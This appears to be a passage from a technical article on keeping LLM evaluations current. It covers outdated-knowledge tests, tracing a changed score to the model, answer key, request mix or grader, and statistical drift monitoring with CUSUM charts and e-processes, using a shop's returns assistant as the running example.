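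Eight models with search nearly always found the change when asked directly at high reasoning effort. With their providers' own search tools, their accuracy on deaths was a median of 27.5 points lower for indirect requests than for direct ones at high effort, and 40.5 points lower at low effort. The gap was smaller for people who had left office, at 15 points with high effort and 18.7 with low, perhaps because models treat office-holders as likely to change. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths occurred because the model made no search that could have revealed the death.

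Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect request only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts with search switched off. The test therefore cleanly measures whether search corrects an outdated assumption, but its failure rates are much higher than users would see with ordinary requests. The returns assistant has an easier task, because the shop can have it look up the policy every time. An assistant that plans a customer's purchases might still assume the old return period without checking it.

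More reasoning closes much of the gap. With a common search tool, GPT-5.4's accuracy on indirect requests about deaths rose from 35.5% at low effort to 94.5% at high effort. But high effort also took many searches, with a median of 16 per request in a related comparison.

Search also makes scores harder to compare. The same model can do better or worse with a different search tool, and in *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) all five models did best on FreshQA with their own provider's search. The web also changes between runs, so a tester can't repeat an earlier test exactly, even with the same tool. This is why Hu and colleagues used fixed documents for their controlled test.

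### What renewed tests cost

FreshQA stays current by keeping its questions and updating the answer key. Daily Oracle and *BlindToChange* instead draw new questions from new events, which also keeps the answers out of existing models' training data.

If the questions stay the same, testers can still compare results item by item, but they have to know which answer key was used for each result. A model that scores 80% in March and 76% in July may have given the same answers both times. A comparison between two models is fair only if both answer on the same day or the tester scores each by the key for its own date.

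New questions add a second source of uncertainty. Suppose a system gets 80% of 200 questions right in March and 76% of a fresh 200 in July. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 12-point fall to a 4-point rise. Running the March model on the July questions is only partly helpful, because if its score also falls, the new questions may be harder or the model's knowledge may be four months older.

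Another limitation of *BlindToChange* is that each model in the main results answered a different set of questions, because a change is useful only if it happened after the model's cutoff and the model held the outdated belief. To compare models directly, Phukan and colleagues needed questions that passed this filter for all of them, and they limited the comparison to five of the eight models. The events *BlindToChange* currently uses will also be unusable for newer models, whose training data will include them.

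Ahmed and colleagues froze their test instead. They keep each version of the questions and documents, with a log of later changes, so that others can repeat an old result exactly. However, a frozen test measures only how well a system would have done on the date of the snapshot.

An answer key that records when each answer is valid avoids part of this trade-off. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) generates questions from databases of dated facts, which reduces the work of updating a test. It also checks the dates in a model's explanation, so it would catch an assistant that correctly answers "14 days" but says the rule began in January. With such a key, the shop could score every stored answer by the day the assistant gave it, so "30 days" would count as right on 30 June and wrong for a purchase made on 1 July.

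## How can a changed score be traced to its cause?

To trace a changed score, a tester keeps dated copies of everything behind the old score and replaces them with the current versions one at a time. Between two measurements, any of these may have changed:

- the model, or the software and hardware that run it
- the developer's instructions
- the tools that the system uses and the documents it retrieves
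- the usage profile
- the facts
- the answer key
- the grader

The right repair depends on why the score changed. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that a wrong answer caused by a provider's update needs a different repair from one caused by an outdated document index. If only the grader has changed, the assistant may not need repair.

A changed fact affects a test score only through the key, the documents or the questions, so an outdated test can miss it.

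### Replacing one component at a time

Suppose the assistant scored 88% on a test of returns and delivery questions in January and scores 79% now. Since then the shop has changed some policies, customers have begun to ask about them more often, and the provider has replaced the model. The tester still has the January questions, answers and key, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Grade the January answers with the current key. The score falls to 82%.
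2. Weight those results by the current mix of requests. The score falls to 80%.
3. Run the current model on the same questions. The score falls to 79%.

In this order, the key accounts for 6 points of the fall, the mix for 2 and the model for 1. The first two steps reuse stored answers, so variation between runs can't affect them. The third needs new runs. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two independent scores of about 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a 1-point fall could easily be due to chance.

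A small total can also hide large changes that cancel out. Suppose 10% of requests in January, and 12.5% now, concern policies that have changed, and the shares of right answers are as follows:

| Questions | January model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policies | 90% | 80% |
| Changed policies, January key | 70% | 10% |
| Changed policies, current key | 10% | 72% |

The current model knows the new policies but does 10 points worse on everything else. These figures give the following overall scores:

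| Answer key and mix | January model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| January key, January mix | 88% | 73% |
| Current key, January mix | 82% | 79.2% |
| January key, current mix | 87.5% | 71.3% |
| Current key, current mix | 80% | 79% |

If the tester replaces the model first, the score falls from 88% to 73%, partly because the January key marks up-to-date answers as wrong. Switching to the current key then raises the score to 79.2%, and switching to the current mix lowers it to 79%. In this order, the model accounts for a fall of 15 points instead of 1, and the key for a gain of 6.2 points instead of a fall of 6.

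*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) addresses this problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among several contributors. The method averages each component's effect over every possible order of replacement. In the example, the averages over the six orders are −8.5 points for the model, −0.9 for the mix and +0.4 for the key, which add up to the 9-point fall. The paper applies the method to changes in a model's data, but the arithmetic is the same for a change of model or key. *ShapShift* (2026) describes later work that separates changes in the inputs from changes in the correct answers to the same inputs.

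To choose between the two models, the shop should compare them under the current key and mix, and look at changed and unchanged policies separately. The average is less useful for this choice because half of the six orders involve grading the current model by the January key, which no longer matters to any customer. The number of scores needed for the average also grows quickly, from 8 for three components to 128 for seven.

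### Has the grader changed?

When a language model grades the answers, its provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current grader regularly regrade anchors, which are stored answers that people have already graded. The answers and the human grades stay fixed, so any change in the gap between the model's grades and the human grades must come from the grader.

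Li's method attributes a changed score to the grader if the anchors trigger an alarm before the product's scores do, or within a set number of items afterwards. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. It also correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs after a stricter grading prompt lowered the product's scores. However, if the grader and the product get worse together, the method attributes the change only to the grader. A shop should therefore regrade recent answers with a trusted grader before it decides that the assistant is fine. Li tested the method on constructed data streams and has not shown how it performs on a live product.

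### When the old model is gone

If the provider withdraws the January model, a tester who saved its answers can still calculate every score in the example. A tester who saved only the questions, the key and the 88% score can calculate scores only for the current model. This second tester can use only the orders that replace the model first, and so would attribute a 15-point fall to it.

Saved answers don't show how the old model would have handled new questions or new instructions. Suppose the shop rewrote its instructions the same week the provider replaced the model. The shop can run the current model with the old instructions but not the old model with the new ones, so it can't find out whether the new instructions would have helped the old model as much as they help the current one. If the score on a new set of questions is lower, the shop also can't tell whether the questions are harder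 or the model is worse.

Chishti and colleagues recommend logging a model identifier and a timestamp with every result, though this doesn't show which part of the provider's system changed.

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 recommends a final robustness assessment when an organisation retires a neural network. Similarly, customers told that a model will be withdrawn can run it on their newest questions and instructions before then and save the answers.

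### Combining fixed and renewed questions

No single set of questions can detect every kind of change. A practical design combines four sources of evidence:

| Part | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with stable answers | effects of a new model, new instructions or a server fault | outdated facts, and questions that have leaked into training data |
| Regularly renewed questions | outdated knowledge and documents | small changes, because new questions may be easier or harder |
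| Repeated rewordings | sensitivity to phrasing and variation between runs | mistakes that occur with every phrasing |
| Logged exposure and failures | changes in the usage profile and in the rate of known failures | failures that nobody notices |

In the example, a fixed set of questions on unchanged policies would have revealed the 10-point loss that barely showed in the overall score. In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Harada (2026) tested such a set on ChatGPT 5.4. The questions made the model choose between two options on sensitive health topics. The study covers a single day in March 2026, so it provides a baseline but doesn't show how well the questions detect change.

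Fixed questions can leak into training data if someone publishes them or a provider trains on customers' requests. Suppose a new model has memorised the answers to 20% of the set and gets 80% of the rest right. It scores 84%, so if the old model also scored 84%, the leak hides a real fall of 4 points. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk. A tester can also compare the model's score on the fixed questions with its scores on reworded versions and on new questions of the same kind. A much higher score on the originals suggests leakage, although ordinary sensitivity to wording can also produce a gap.

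Adding questions changes what a score measures. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) therefore freezes each edition of a test and starts collecting evidence from scratch for the next. In one experiment, the test grew from 40 questions to 70 and then to 100, and each edition received a third of the total allowance for false alarms. Restarting discards earlier evidence, which is one reason to also keep a fixed set of questions.

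Pan and colleagues recommend logging the information the system retrieved and any human intervention, in addition to exposure and versions. With such a log, the shop could check whether its failures began with a new model or a new document.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Testing every day raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many rewordings does. With a 5% false-alarm rate and fresh data each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days without a change is 79%. Retesting accumulated data after each new result has a similar effect. Li ran such a test on streams in which the grader never changed, and it raised an alarm in 75% of them.

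Some drift detectors use a fixed threshold that ignores sample size, so they can raise false alarms on small samples, where chance differences are larger. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data without any drift. The population stability index, a common measure of how far new data differ from old, raised an alarm every day with 50 records a day, but on fewer than 2 days with 200, at its usual threshold of 0.2. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms for three other detectors, but the paper's detailed tables show the same number of false alarms with and without it.

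### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence from many days, so it can detect a fall too small to stand out on any one of them. Suppose the assistant answers 100 fixed questions a day, and its daily score averages 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The shop wants to detect a fall of 3 points. It starts the sum at S = 0 and updates it each day:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + 90 − 1.5 − today's score).

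The allowance of 1.5 points, half the fall the shop wants to detect, stops ordinary variation from building up in S. If the score drops to 87% and stays there, S rises by 1.5 a day and reaches 12 after eight days. A single score of 87% would not be unusual, since it is only one standard deviation below average.

The threshold determines both the rate of false alarms and the delay. If daily scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the averages are:

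| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when S passes 12 | about 340 days | 8 days |
| Alarm when S passes 15 | about 930 days | 10 days |
| Alarm on any single score below 81.75% | about 340 days | 25 days |

The chart also works on individual answers. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgical results, describes a version with logarithmic weights. If the chart is set to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%, each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, to the sum, and each success subtracts 0.12. The sum again cannot fall below zero.

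A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Li instead uses an e-process, which limits the chance of ever raising one. An e-process resembles a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the expected total doesn't grow, and a starting stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the total as often as they like and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

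*KAISEN* (2026) recommends choosing a threshold by weighing the harm caused by delay against the work that false alarms create. It tested three CUSUM thresholds on simulated changes in clinical risk models and recommended none as a default. With the middle threshold, 8 of the 48 changes went undetected. The simulations used three random seeds, the numbers that start each run. All 27 false alarms came from one seed, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from another. The average delay excludes missed changes, so a strict threshold can appear to detect changes faster than it does.

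### Monitoring live language models

AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a monitor for 25 language models available through online interfaces. The site tests coding every four hours and reasoning and tool use daily. It applies the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart, to each model's daily median score on each set of tasks. The test compares each median with the running average of past scores instead of a fixed target, and adds up the shortfalls beyond a small daily allowance. For coding and reasoning, the allowance is 0.01 and the alarm threshold is 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, a median that stays 0.06 below the running average adds 0.05 a day, so an alarm takes about six days. In practice it takes longer because the running average also falls, and a very slow decline may never trigger an alarm.

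The site runs two fixed tasks every hour to detect sudden falls in scores, and compares recent results with the previous week's. It raises an alarm only if the fall is at least 12 points and statistically significant at the 1% level. This check caught all 22 falls from 100 to 50 that the site inserted into old records, with a median delay of four hours, but smaller falls would be harder to detect.

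On 8 November 2026, the site reported that none of its 75 Page-Hinkley detectors had fired. This could mean that no model had become worse or that the detectors weren't sensitive enough. In Li's experiments, a carefully calibrated Page-Hinkley detector kept false alarms within its limit but detected a grader's shift towards leniency only 8% of the time. The site also offers a service that sends requests to models that have no active alarms, and this description of the monitor comes from the site itself.

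### When does evidence expire?

Xie argues in *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) that after an alarm, an operator may have to suspend old guarantees and establish them again under the new conditions. Meanwhile, the operator can switch to a fallback, ask people to review answers or turn off the affected feature.

Engineers should retest a system after a known change, without waiting for an alarm. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a reliability case, a document that states the system's function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measures, tests, monitoring and limits. It should also list the changes that make the evidence out of date, including changes to the documents that the system retrieves. Their example, on self-driving cars, has a heading for limits and renewal but lists only limits, so anyone who copied it would still have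 to add the changes that require new evidence.

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 would also require regular tests of a network in use. At intervals based on risk, the operator would have to collect data representative of current use and apply the same thresholds as in the original validation. If the network keeps learning, the operator would have to test it on the old and new data. A re-evaluation would repeat the original validation and document how the network and its domain of use have changed. These clauses don't list a changed fact as a reason to retest, so an organisation whose system gives answers that depend on current policies has to add that reason itself.

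For the returns assistant, the triggers could be:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, or an alarm from regular monitoring | fixed questions, renewed questions and rewordings |
| New instructions or tools | the tasks they affect, and a sample of the others |
| New policy or document | the answer key first, then questions about that policy with dates before and after the change |
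| New mix of requests | only new kinds of request, if the failure rate for each existing kind is known and still valid |
| New grader | the anchors, then a sample of stored answers |

In regulated software, a significant change in behaviour may also require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator, as Zhou notes.

### How much testing is worth the cost?

Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that continuous testing adds computing costs and can slow releases. A full check of the shop's fifty rewordings takes about 185,000 runs, so running it daily would take about 67.5 million a year. If the shop instead ran 100 fixed questions every day and the full check four times a year, it would need about 780,000 runs, or just over 1% as many.

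The usual reply to the cost objection is to test more often where failure would do more harm. Bajaj proposes separate failure limits for systems that make critical decisions, serve customers, support staff or are still experimental. Cheap checks can also run between full tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes one that uses inputs for which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output distribution. The paper reports detecting subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of other methods and running the check on 131 endpoints.

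A monitor that combines all topics can miss a problem that affects only one of them. Li simulated a mild fall in quality on a single topic. The combined monitor never detected it, even when a strong grader checked 30% of the answers, while separate monitors for each topic did detect it with the same amount of grading. The shop could therefore keep separate charts for returns and delivery, with a higher threshold on each to keep the total number of false alarms the same.
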